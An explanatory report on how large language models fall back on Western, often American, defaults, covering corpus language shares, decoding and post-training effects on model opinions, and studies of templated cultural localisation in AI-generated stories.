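# Western defaults in AI models and how they spread through global use

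## What a default narrative is and what makes one Western

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who asks one when the tax year ends, or what to do with a wrapped present at a party, rarely names a country, so the answer has to assume one or cover several. Researchers have been measuring these assumptions since about 2023. The assumed setting is often the United States, or more loosely the English-speaking and Western European world, even when the question is in another language.

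Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but when Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. Japanese speakers of English often do the reverse, calling a pumpkin green when asked in English and orange when asked about pumpkins in America. The GPT-4o exchange is a pair of screenshots, which don't show how often this happens. The prompt also demanded a one-word answer, so the model couldn't reply that it depends on the pumpkin.

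Still, GPT-4o could state that Japanese pumpkins are green when asked directly, so it didn't answer orange for lack of that fact. A model's cultural knowledge is the set of facts about a society that it can state correctly when asked directly, and a model can have this knowledge and fail to use it. The orange answer may be such a failure, or it may not be a failure at all, since both colours are correct somewhere. A model that regularly picks one culture's answer where several are equally valid shows a cultural preference. Which explanation fits depends on whether a question in Japanese establishes where the asker lives, since orange would be a correct answer for a Japanese speaker in Ohio.

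Cases where a model knows a custom but doesn't use it are common enough to measure. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on thousands of everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest gives a host in Indonesia a wrapped present, which the host by custom puts aside to open later. The models' free-form advice matched the documented custom 40% to 52% of the time when the prompt named no country, and 58% to 75% of the time when it did. Naming a country doesn't teach a model that country's customs, so most of the gain must come from knowledge the model already had. When given two ready-made options, the same models picked the right one 76% to 87% of the time, but guessing would give 50%, and the two formats are not directly comparable.

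Each of these problems needs a different fix. If a model lacks facts about a society, it needs more data about that society. If it has the facts but doesn't use them, developers need a better way to draw them out. If it favors one valid answer over others, someone has to decide what a fair default would be, because making the model more accurate won't settle that question.

### Defaults and cues

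Default output is what a model produces when the prompt says nothing about the user's culture or country. A default narrative is the plot, framing or set of assumptions the model falls back on in that output. An early-2024 essay in The Conversation describes how, in 2023, ChatGPT was asked about a couple who left a 4% tip in a Madrid restaurant. It suggested that they were frugal, short of money or unhappy with the service, although Spaniards do not generally expect a tip. Given a story in which dinner guests arrive at 8:30 in the evening, ChatGPT offered reasons why they were late, although the story never mentioned when they were due. Every sentence in such a reply may be reasonable, which can make the underlying assumption of an American dinner hour hard to spot.

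A cultural cue is anything in the prompt that signals a culture, such as its language, a country's name or a local word. Localisation means adjusting the model's answer to the culture a cue signals. By these definitions, the orange pumpkin was not quite default output, because the Japanese language was itself a cue, though too weak to change the default. Some languages are weaker cues than others. French is an official language in 29 countries, so a question in French about the emergency number has many correct answers.

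*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests how models respond to increasingly strong cues about a user's country. In the weakest case, the user asks about a picture, such as what the temperature is or how large a room is, with no earlier conversation. In stronger cases, the user first gives one or two hints, such as buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac or giving a phone number in the French format. In the strongest, the user states the country. After a single hint, models asked to name the user's country were right about 80% of the time, but their choice of units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, improved much more slowly. A model can therefore recognize a cue when asked about it directly and still fail to use it when answering the user's question.

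The scoring rules in *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle requests for information, treat a mention of Medicare or the W-2 tax form as a cue that establishes an American context, and a mention of the NHS as one that establishes a British context. Without such a cue, the country counts as unknown, and a reply that presents the US Food and Drug Administration as the authority loses the point unless it prominently warns that the information is American. That exception seems right, because an American answer is much less of a problem when it is labeled.

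### How a model comes to have a default

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. Over an enormous amount of text, the model picks up many facts and habits, without labels for where they hold. If most of the text about pumpkins calls them orange, "orange" becomes the likely continuation. Adding "in Japan" to the question changes the text that the model is continuing, and "green" can become more likely than "orange". This is probably what happened with GPT-4o, although nobody has traced that answer back to its sources.

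A pretrained model may continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further to act as an assistant. This post-training uses example answers, people's choices between rival answers, or rewards for good results. People decide what a helpful reply looks like, how blunt it should be and how many alternatives it should list. These decisions can favour one country's manners without mentioning any country. Post-training could strengthen, weaken or leave unchanged a leaning from pretraining, and the only way to find out which is to compare the same model before and after.

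### What "Western" covers

The worry about mistaking Western habits for universal human ones is older than language models. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) raised it about psychology. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. The United States alone supplied 68%. Many subjects were undergraduates taking psychology courses. The paper called such people WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic.

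A narrow sample does little harm if people are much the same everywhere, so Henrich and colleagues reviewed the experiments that had compared populations. They found that WEIRD subjects were often at the extreme end of the range in visual illusions, fairness, moral reasoning and ideas of the self. They also expected to find many universals, and listed some. They considered the objection that experiments may change their meaning in translation, so that an apparent difference in psychology is really a difference in how people understood the task. They replied that the same methods find similarities in other domains. The objection also applies to studies that give chatbots translated questionnaires.

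In both psychology research and language models, a small part of humanity stands in for the whole, though no one quite decided that it should. The parallel is close but imperfect, because a psychologist can count the undergraduates in a sample, while a model's corpus mixes writers from everywhere and its output need not resemble any actual population.

In this report, "Western" means associated with English-speaking and Western European societies. Studies define the term differently. Henrich and colleagues used it for north-western Europe and the British-descended societies, and admitted in an endnote that the label has "important limitations and problems". Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, wrote of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Whether Spain counts as Western depends on the study. This matters for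 the Madrid tip, because ChatGPT misjudged diners in Western Europe by applying a North American standard.

Americans are unusual among Westerners. Henrich and colleagues cite a survey in six Western countries in which only the Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice cream flavours to a choice of 10, and many studies that rank Americans as the most individualistic people in the world. Models do not consistently follow American values or habits either. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-4o survey questions about values, its answers were closest to those of people in Finland and Andorra. Miao and colleagues asked models to guess a user's country without any cues. The models declined in most of their replies, and when they did guess, they most often chose the United States, yet the same models used metric units.

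People within a country also differ in how they think. Northern and southern Italians differ in reasoning style, and religious conservatives in the West draw on a wider set of moral principles than secular Westerners do. A country's average answer may therefore describe few of its people, and some citizens will find a model's advice foreign even if the model matches that average.

Researchers still mostly rely on averages, usually from the World Values Survey. Since 1981, this academic project has surveyed representative national samples in almost 120 societies, using a standard questionnaire on religion, family, work, politics, gender equality, tolerance of foreigners and other topics. Respondents say, for example, whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad or neither. The project shares a core of questions with a sister survey, the European Values Study.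 Their joint file for 2017 to 2022 holds interviews with more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice. An eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024.

The questionnaire appeals to AI researchers because a model can answer it too. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. Researchers can put a model's answers on the same map and measure the distance to each country. Tao and colleagues did this, but they warn against reading too much into it. People's survey answers have some connection with how they behave, but the same can't be assumed of a chatbot's answers, and a model that answers the survey like a Finn may still write a bedtime story with American defaults.

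### Four links

The full claim about Western defaults is a chain:

1. Models share a default.
2. The default leans Western.
3. Deployment carries it to users elsewhere.
4. Those users change.

The essay in The Conversation goes in one page from a mostly English web to models that "run the risk of erasing cultural differences". That is a fair enough warning, but as a finding it would need separate evidence for each step in between, because any step can hold while the next one fails.

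AI models tend to share an American default, with some exceptions. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions that name no place. Outside English, about 50% of replies gave the American answer. Some American answers are also correct elsewhere (the drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too), and that overlap alone would account for 26% of replies. The excess averages 24 points, but ranges from roughly zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4. *CulTrace* (2025), which examined what happens inside models while they answer questions about particular countries, found that the culture intruding by mistake was the United States in one Gemma model and Japan in one Llama model.

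A shared default need not be Western. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) asked seven American and Chinese models 60 questions about public rules and services, none naming a country. The legal system in the answer tended to match the language of the question, English or Chinese. This is compatible with Mor-Lan and colleagues' result, since a model can follow the user's language and still include an American answer. They counted any appearance of the American answer, and the most common pattern they found was a correct local answer with an American one added. American answers replaced the local ones entirely in only 6.5% of replies.

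A Western default in response to a bare test prompt also doesn't mean that people abroad receive one. Testing a model can't show how many people use it or where. What they type matters too. Veselovsky and colleagues found that starting a prompt with one local word, such as a dish, a currency or a city, was enough to bring out much of the local knowledge, and ordinary messages are full of such words. Sometimes the model supplies no default. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of their questions about which city the user was likely to live in.

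The hardest link to establish is that users change, because the evidence has to come from people. Tao and colleagues suggest that GPT's lean toward self-expression values may lead users to convey more trust, or more support for gender equality, than they otherwise would. Their study didn't include users, so this is a conjecture. Testing it means comparing people who write with a model against similar people who write without one, then checking whether any difference lasts after the first group stops using the model. Someone who sends an American-sounding email drafted by a chatbot may still hold the same opinions as before.

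Two kinds of change are also easy to confuse. Homogenisation means that the texts, ideas or values of different people or groups become more alike. A directional shift means that many people move the same way, whether or not they become more alike. If Indian and American writers' styles shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the gap between them would not change.

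## How training turns an uneven corpus into a default

### What goes into the corpus

Most pretraining text starts as web pages, and the English share of the web depends on whether one counts sites or pages. On 15 August 2026, 49.5% of websites used English and 6.0% used Spanish, the second most common language, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. *www state of multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, a research group that tracks languages online, estimates that about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% are in Chinese. The same group found that multilingual sites offer five languages on average, so counts of sites and pages can easily differ.

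Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of part of the web. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that about 40% of its documents are in English. In December 2024 Common Crawl started a project to address what it calls the "overrepresentation of English-language content".

Developers then raise English's share when they select training data. English made up about 90% of the corpus for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and nearly 93% for OpenAI's older GPT-3, according to figures collected in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda estimated them for newer open models. They had each model write 100,000 passages with no prompt, identified the language of each passage, and found far more English than in Common Crawl. When they tested the method on Llama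 2, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well (a rank correlation of about 0.8). But a correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct shares, so the method may still overstate English.

Developers have a reason to choose this mix. Takase and Honda found that scores on maths and general knowledge in Japanese rose with the total computing power spent on training, so a developer who wants higher scores gains little by adding Japanese text. Scores on knowledge of Japan rose instead with the computing power spent on Japanese text. Sarashina2.2, a small model with a lot of Japanese in its training data, scored 52 on one set of questions about Japan, while Qwen2.5, about ten times its size, scored 35. On maths problems in Japanese, Sarashina2.2 scored 60 and Qwen2.5 scored 82. The trend is loose and the models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a model can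 become very good at Japanese without learning much about Japan.

Models have hardly any text to learn from in smaller languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, an older multilingual corpus, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, which is a few novels' worth of text for a language with tens of millions of speakers. The review also describes the English version of the corpus as heavy on Wikipedia, patents and American news.

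The English in these corpora is mostly American. Nayeem and Rafiei counted how often each form in 1,813 pairs of American and British forms appeared in six pretraining corpora. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the occurrences, and American vocabulary 61% to 75%. The United States has about five times Britain's population, but schools and governments in India, Nigeria and Australia also use British conventions, so American forms look overrepresented relative to the populations of the countries that use each convention. Spelling is only a rough sign of where a text comes from, and weak evidence of what its author takes for granted.

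*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compares 10,000 web documents in each of four languages on 12 features of narrative. German and French were generally closest to English, while Arabic passages had more spatial grounding, which roughly means that they tied events more firmly to places. The software scored machine translations into English, which may have added or removed some differences.

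The probability of a particular answer depends on the balance within the text that bears on the question. A count of languages doesn't measure that balance, so none of these percentages can be read as that probability.

### How generation exaggerates a lean

Suppose 60% of dinner parties in the relevant text begin at seven and 40% at nine, and a model has learned these proportions exactly. If it picks each continuation at random according to its probabilities, about 60% of its dinner parties will begin at seven. If it always picks the most likely continuation, all of them will begin at seven.

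Many systems fall in between. A setting called temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, seven o'clock rises from 60% to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, and at T = 0.2 it rises to 88%. Under the likeliest-answer rule, an answer doesn't need a majority to be chosen every time; 30% of the text is enough if its seven rivals have 10% each.

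The effect compounds because a story involves many such choices. If five details each split 60 to 40 independently, only 8% of human stories (0.6⁵) would have the more common version of all five, but a model that always picks the most likely option would write that story every time. A model's default story can therefore combine common details in a way that few human stories do.

This example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate its size, because real details aren't independent and real models don't reproduce their corpora exactly. A cue can also change the starting percentages, though it may not change them enough. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models wrote mainly American English when the prompt didn't specify a variety. Asking for British English moved them toward British forms but didn't always remove the American default. Products can also add their own leanings at this stage,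 for example when an image system rewrites the user's prompt without showing the user.

### Before and after post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on example answers. Preference tuning, which uses comparisons between answers, often follows. It sometimes relies on a reward model, a separate program that scores answers by how much people would probably like them.

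*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was an early attempt to see how these stages change a model's opinions. It compared nine open models: two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven assistants built from them. The questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. The researchers used the 245 questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each question, they compared the model's probabilities for the answer options with the shares of people who chose them. Their agreement score was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, so identical distributions score 1.

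Before post-training, Llama 2's answers agreed more with Nigerians' than with Americans', by 2.5 percentage points. Llama 2 Chat's answers agreed more with Americans', by 3.5 points. Every model tested made the same switch. The United States also gained on Jordan and China. It did not gain significantly on Germany or Australia, but it did not on Brazil either, so the change is hard to call a simple shift toward the West. The shifts are a few points each, and the models are now old.

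Post-training also widened gaps in ability. Ryan and colleagues had the models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models did about equally badly with all three dialects. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral raised accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian.

Ryan and colleagues also studied the reward model used to train an assistant called Starling. On 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, the reward model ranked countries much as American adults did in a Gallup poll. But Starling's own rankings stayed close to those of its base model, so the training did not pass these preferences on to the assistant. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the preference tuning contained too few questions of this kind for the rewards to affect how Starling answered them.

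Because the researchers compared finished models that others had released, they couldn't change one part of the training at a time. Their results show that something in post-training moved the models toward American opinion, but don't identify what it was.

### When values settle

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) further trained four small base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

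Most of the change came early, during supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the examples. WildChat is a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 38 percentage points, within about the first tenth of the training steps. Alpaca is a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers, 67% of them supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca made it 15 points more supportive but no more neutral. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, with no particular view of immigration in mind.

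Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the models' positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as "minimal to no value drift", which understates some of their results, since support on climate change rose by as much as 27 points under one method. Their explanation for the generally small changes is still convincing. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed in tone, length or style, so the model couldn't learn from them to prefer one position over another.

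To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. Preference tuning with these pairs could move the models' positions, but how far depended on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, added 53 points of support on immigration when the pairs favoured support. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which rewards answers that score well but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, left the positions almost unchanged.

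### Mixing opinions in known proportions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of post-training data to find out whether a model trained on a dataset that leans 70 to 30 leans by the same amount or further. They used American survey questions and compared two groups at a time: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

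Liu and colleagues used half of these questions for training, each in 25 wordings. For every pair of groups, they made 11 versions of the training data that differed only in whose answers counted as right. The first group's share of those answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along five paths. Each path began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and either stopped there or continued with DPO, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or with both in either order. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how their rewards compare. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so the last stage usually started from a model with no strong preference.

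The agreement score shows which group the trained model sides with:

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here p is the first group's share of the training answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test questions on which the model gives the first or the second group's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means that it sides with each equally often. The amplification score compares this with the mixture:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p, when p is above 0.5

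Amp(p) = p − Agr(p), when p is below 0.5

If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats on 85% of the questions, the amplification is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The table averages these scores over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training path | Questions in the training data | Other questions |
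|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

In these experiments, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the post-training data on questions that the training covered, with one exception among the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. On other questions, the models still moved toward the group with more answers in the data, but by less than that group's share of the data would suggest.

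GRPO's low scores are surprising. If the reward favours one answer 60% of the time, a model that always gives that answer earns the reward 60% of the time, while a model that copies the 60-40 split earns it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The reward should therefore push a model to always give the majority answer. Liu and colleagues suggest this may not have happened because GRPO learns from differences among the model's own attempts, eight per question here, and has little to learn from when most of them agree. DPO makes models put very high probability on one answer, which would explain why GRPO had the least effect after DPO.

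The ranking of the methods also depends on which score is used. Agreement is based only on the model's most likely answer, so a slight lean counts as much as a firm one, as in the dinner party example. When Liu and colleagues used the full set of probabilities instead, all five paths still showed amplification, but less of it, and SFT's score fell the most. Some of the exaggeration that seems to come from training therefore comes from picking a single answer.

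Some models learned to write out a chain of reasoning before they answered, which kept their agreement scores close to the mixture rather than above it. They still acquired the preference, so a corpus that was 80% Republican produced a model that leaned Republican to about that extent.

In another check, their base models chose the first option on roughly 95% or more of the questions before any post-training. The apparent agreement with Nigerians that Ryan and colleagues found before post-training may therefore partly reflect the order of the options, although they used other models and looked at probabilities instead of single choices.

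All the groups in Liu and colleagues' experiments are American. The algorithms don't refer to parties or churches, so a mixture of American and Indonesian answers might well behave the same way, but that is an inference. National cultures differ in language and in what people know as well as in opinion, and no survey scale runs from the American answer to the Indonesian one.

### Why balanced data may not undo a preference

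More training on balanced data can correct a lopsided model, depending on the training method. Liu and colleagues tested this on 11 Llama models whose preferences ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every model back to the middle, using a mix of answers from the two sides somewhere between 40-60 and 60-40. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and correcting a strongly partisan model with DPO required a clear majority of answers from the other side.

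The reason is in DPO's formula, which measures progress from a frozen copy of the starting model. When a share p of the comparisons favours the first group's answer, the formula's ideal result multiplies the starting odds of that answer by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to the copy. Liu and colleagues set it at 0.1. With p = 0.5 the factor is 1, so balanced data leaves the old preference exactly where it was, however extreme. With p = 0.6 the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and even odds become 58 to 1. Actual training needn't reach this ideal, but the formula accounts for both DPO's exaggeration and its failure to undo an old preference.

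Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were less predictable. With DPO first and GRPO last, no mixture could restore balance in 5 Qwen models, 8 OLMo models and 4 of the 11 Llama models. This path had exaggerated bias the least in the earlier experiment, so a method that adds little bias can still preserve bias already in the model.

Restoring a model to an even score doesn't erase the effects of its earlier lean either. Liu and colleagues instructed models to ignore the question and give the other side's answer. Models that had been balanced from the start complied on 58% of the questions where they could switch, compared with 7% for models that had started out Republican and then become balanced. An audit of the final scores alone would have missed this difference.

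Preferences can also pass from one model to another. Developers often save money by distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from the answers of a larger teacher. Liu and colleagues took pairs of teachers with opposite preferences and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three test sets, on school maths, general knowledge and common sense. None of the questions asked for an opinion. They then trained students on the answers and gave them the survey questions. The students of opposite teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers, whichever test set the answers came from, including the maths problems. This was also true of students from other model families.

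WildChat may be a case of this outside the laboratory. Bhatia and colleagues think its neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, a habit from one company's chatbot can spread to any model that trains on the conversations. American defaults could spread the same way, and more slowly through model-written text that ends up in later pretraining corpora. However, Liu and colleagues tested only American group opinions.

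### Data, annotators or written principles

Explanations of Western defaults tend to focus on the data, the people who rate answers, or the principles that developers write for their models. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

These studies directly tested only the effect of the data. Liu and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues each changed the post-training data, held the rest constant, and saw the models' positions change. The causal evidence on pretraining is weaker. Takase and Honda compared models that differed in many ways at once, and they measured knowledge of Japan, which a model can have without favouring Japanese answers.

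The experiment closest to national cultures has the least clear results. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) further trained a multilingual model on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They tested its responses to 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, in 13 languages, before and after this training. When the training text came from the Bible or the Quran, between 9% and 43% of the answers changed, but on average only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. The researchers conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause. The model was tiny by current standards and wasn't a chatbot, so the result may not apply to today's chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that training on Korean text gives a model Korean values.

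Human raters are a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence for it. OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ryan and colleagues report that most later datasets of human preferences lack such information. Three of the four preference-tuned models they studied got their feedback from GPT-4 rather than people, yet these also moved toward American opinion. Human raters could have influenced them only indirectly, through GPT-4 or the example answers. Liu and colleagues come close to varying the raters by using mixtures that imitate groups with different opinions, but real raters also judge tone, length and manners.

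The effect of written principles is even harder to isolate. A rule such as "be direct" or "present several views" affects a model through the examples and ratings that people or other models produce under it, so a study that finds an effect of the data can't show whether it came from the principle or from the people or models applying it. None of these experiments varied either the principles or the raters while holding the other fixed. Doing so would require training the same base model several times on the same prompts, first with raters in, say, Lagos and Chicago following the same instructions, and then with one group of raters following different instructions.

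## Default plots and images

The experiments on training mostly used survey questions. People also ask chatbots for stories and pictures, where a default can appear in the plot or the background.

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Rettberg and Wigers had gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country or territory. They included the word "potential" because the model often summarised existing novels without it in early tests. They later added 50 stories using a prompt that named no nationality.

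In the typical American story, a woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in the city. An old friend or neighbour tells her about the town's problem, which may be a drought, a shrinking population or a developer who plans to tear down historic buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers its pride, and she decides to stay. Of the 50 American titles, 23 begin with "The Last Train".

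The typical Norwegian story takes place in a village by a fjord or a mountain. The heroine, often called Freya or Astrid, walks into the forest and meets a guardian spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She restores the balance by organising the village or by coming to terms with herself. Twenty of these stories are titled "The Whispering Pines". In one Ghanaian story, the elders are weary and the young are too absorbed in their smartphones to learn the traditions, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances.

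Some Indian protagonists are exceptions and want to leave the village to get an education, though many of them come back. But the plot appears even where it fits badly. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp. The heroine holds meetings, the villagers paint murals, the world protests, and a peace agreement lets everyone go home.

Rettberg and Wigers distinguish bias in surface details from bias in plot structure. The surface details of the Norwegian stories look Norwegian mainly to outsiders, since few women in Norway today are called Freya and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. A Norwegian editor could correct the names and trees without changing the plot. Scholars of narrative call this underlying sequence of events the fabula and distinguish it from the way a text tells those events, as Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) explain in *Narrative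 Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*. The fabula of Norway's best-known folktales is almost the opposite of the one in these stories. Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

Nobody counted how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot. Rettberg read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, sampled those from many other countries, and found that after about ten stories from a country, the rest repeated the same material. This is a reader's judgement, though the titles make it plausible. Only the 50 stories without a nationality are default output in the sense used here, and the paper does not analyse them separately. It does show how much stays the same when the nationality in the prompt changes.

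### Is the plot American?

Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the plot is American, because so much of the training data is American and because the plot resembles those of Hallmark films, which are sentimental American television movies. They cite a New York Times analysis of 424 Hallmark films, in which 40% of the heroines return to the small town where they grew up. Unlike Hallmark films, however, the generated stories contain almost no romance.

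These comparisons can't show whether the plot is American. Hallmark films are one company's genre and the Askeladden tales are folktales, so their differences from a modern short story may be due to genre. The study had no collection of human-written stories for comparison. A better test would count how often the plot appears in recent short stories by American, Norwegian and Ghanaian authors. If the Americans don't use it more often than the others, it would be hard to justify calling it American.

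Filtering and post-training could instead explain the bland plot. Developers remove violent pages from the training data, then train models to refuse requests that involve extremism, sexual exploitation or self-harm. Many novels are about these subjects. A story that avoids them still needs a conflict, and a village that has lost interest in its heritage is a very safe one. Rettberg and Wigers think the Palestinian and Israeli stories are probably mild because of both deliberate filtering and the model's tendency to reproduce common patterns.

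*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) provides the missing human comparison, though without nationalities. D K and Hatzel took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories in response to prompts, and gave them to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 100 sets of three stories, readers in India and Nigeria chose which of two stories had a narrative more similar to the third. Software that agreed with them about 80% of the time judged thousands more sets.

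When the reference story was by a person and the choice was between a story by another person and one by a model, the software chose the other person's story only 31% of the time. When the reference was by a model and one of the choices was by the same model, the software chose that story 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. So the models' stories resembled each other, and they also usually resembled a given human story more than another person's story did, as one would expect if they were close to an average.

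D K and Hatzel also tested a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, after successive stages of post-training. Its stories were least alike after supervised fine-tuning and grew more alike after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Raising the temperature made the stories more varied after supervised fine-tuning but had little effect after the later stages. These results support the idea that post-training narrows the range of plots. The researchers left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories, so the test can't show how much narrowing happens during supervised fine-tuning.

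The two explanations are compatible. Post-training could push a model toward a single safe plot, while the balance of the pretraining data determines which one. We therefore can't tell whether stories are American from evidence that they are alike.

Chinese fiction provides a partial check on whether models always default to the small-town plot. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek continued the same opening five times. All five continuations went from amnesia through new information and a growing conflict to a newly acquired power or token and a battle. None included a festival, so a model can have a strong default plot that is very different from the small-town one. But the shared opening must explain some of the similarity between the continuations, and DeepSeek might still write about a village festival if asked for a Norwegian story.

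### Changing the names and keeping the story

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) extended the nationality test to five models. Each model wrote children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty or corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. The paper distinguishes templated localisation, which puts local names, foods and places into a generic story, from holistic localisation, in which the culture also shapes the plot, themes and values. In templated stories, an American boy gets too much change after buying a sandwich, and an Indian boy gets too much after buying a samosa. A holistic Indian story might be about a rickshaw driver who turns round in Mumbai traffic to return a bag.

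To tell which kind the models produced, they trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the text. On stories by GPT-4o mini, it scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score 0.005. They then hid the words most strongly associated with each nationality. With 11% of the vocabulary hidden, the classifier did no better than chance. For the other models, the figure was between 9% and 17%. The remaining text shared phrases across countries. For example, at least one story for each of the 193 nationalities contained the words "there lived a young boy named".

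This is good evidence that names and objects account for most of the visible difference, but weaker evidence that nothing else differs. The classifier was trained on complete stories, so it may have learned to rely on the names and ignore subtler signs that a classifier trained on the masked stories might find. Bhatt and colleagues found that even the masked stories were slightly more alike within a nationality than between nationalities, which suggests that such signs exist. Their measure also compares wording, so it can miss a plot that two stories share.

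All five of these models date from 2025 or earlier. D K and Hatzel used newer models but didn't ask them for stories from particular countries, so neither study shows whether the 2026 models still default to plots in which characters return home to organise a festival.

### Separating the language from the nationality

Rettberg and Wigers wrote their prompts in English, which may itself cue an American kind of story. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that can separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the nationality it mentions. Three small open models wrote about 350,000 bedtime stories for parents who introduced themselves in the prompt, for instance as a working-class Muslim mother from Egypt with a six-year-old son. The prompts cover 27 nationalities, and every combination of nationality, religion, class, parent and child appears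 in each of eight languages. Researchers can therefore isolate the effect of language by comparing the stories the Egyptian mother gets in English and in Japanese, and the effect of nationality by comparing her English stories with those for an otherwise identical American mother.

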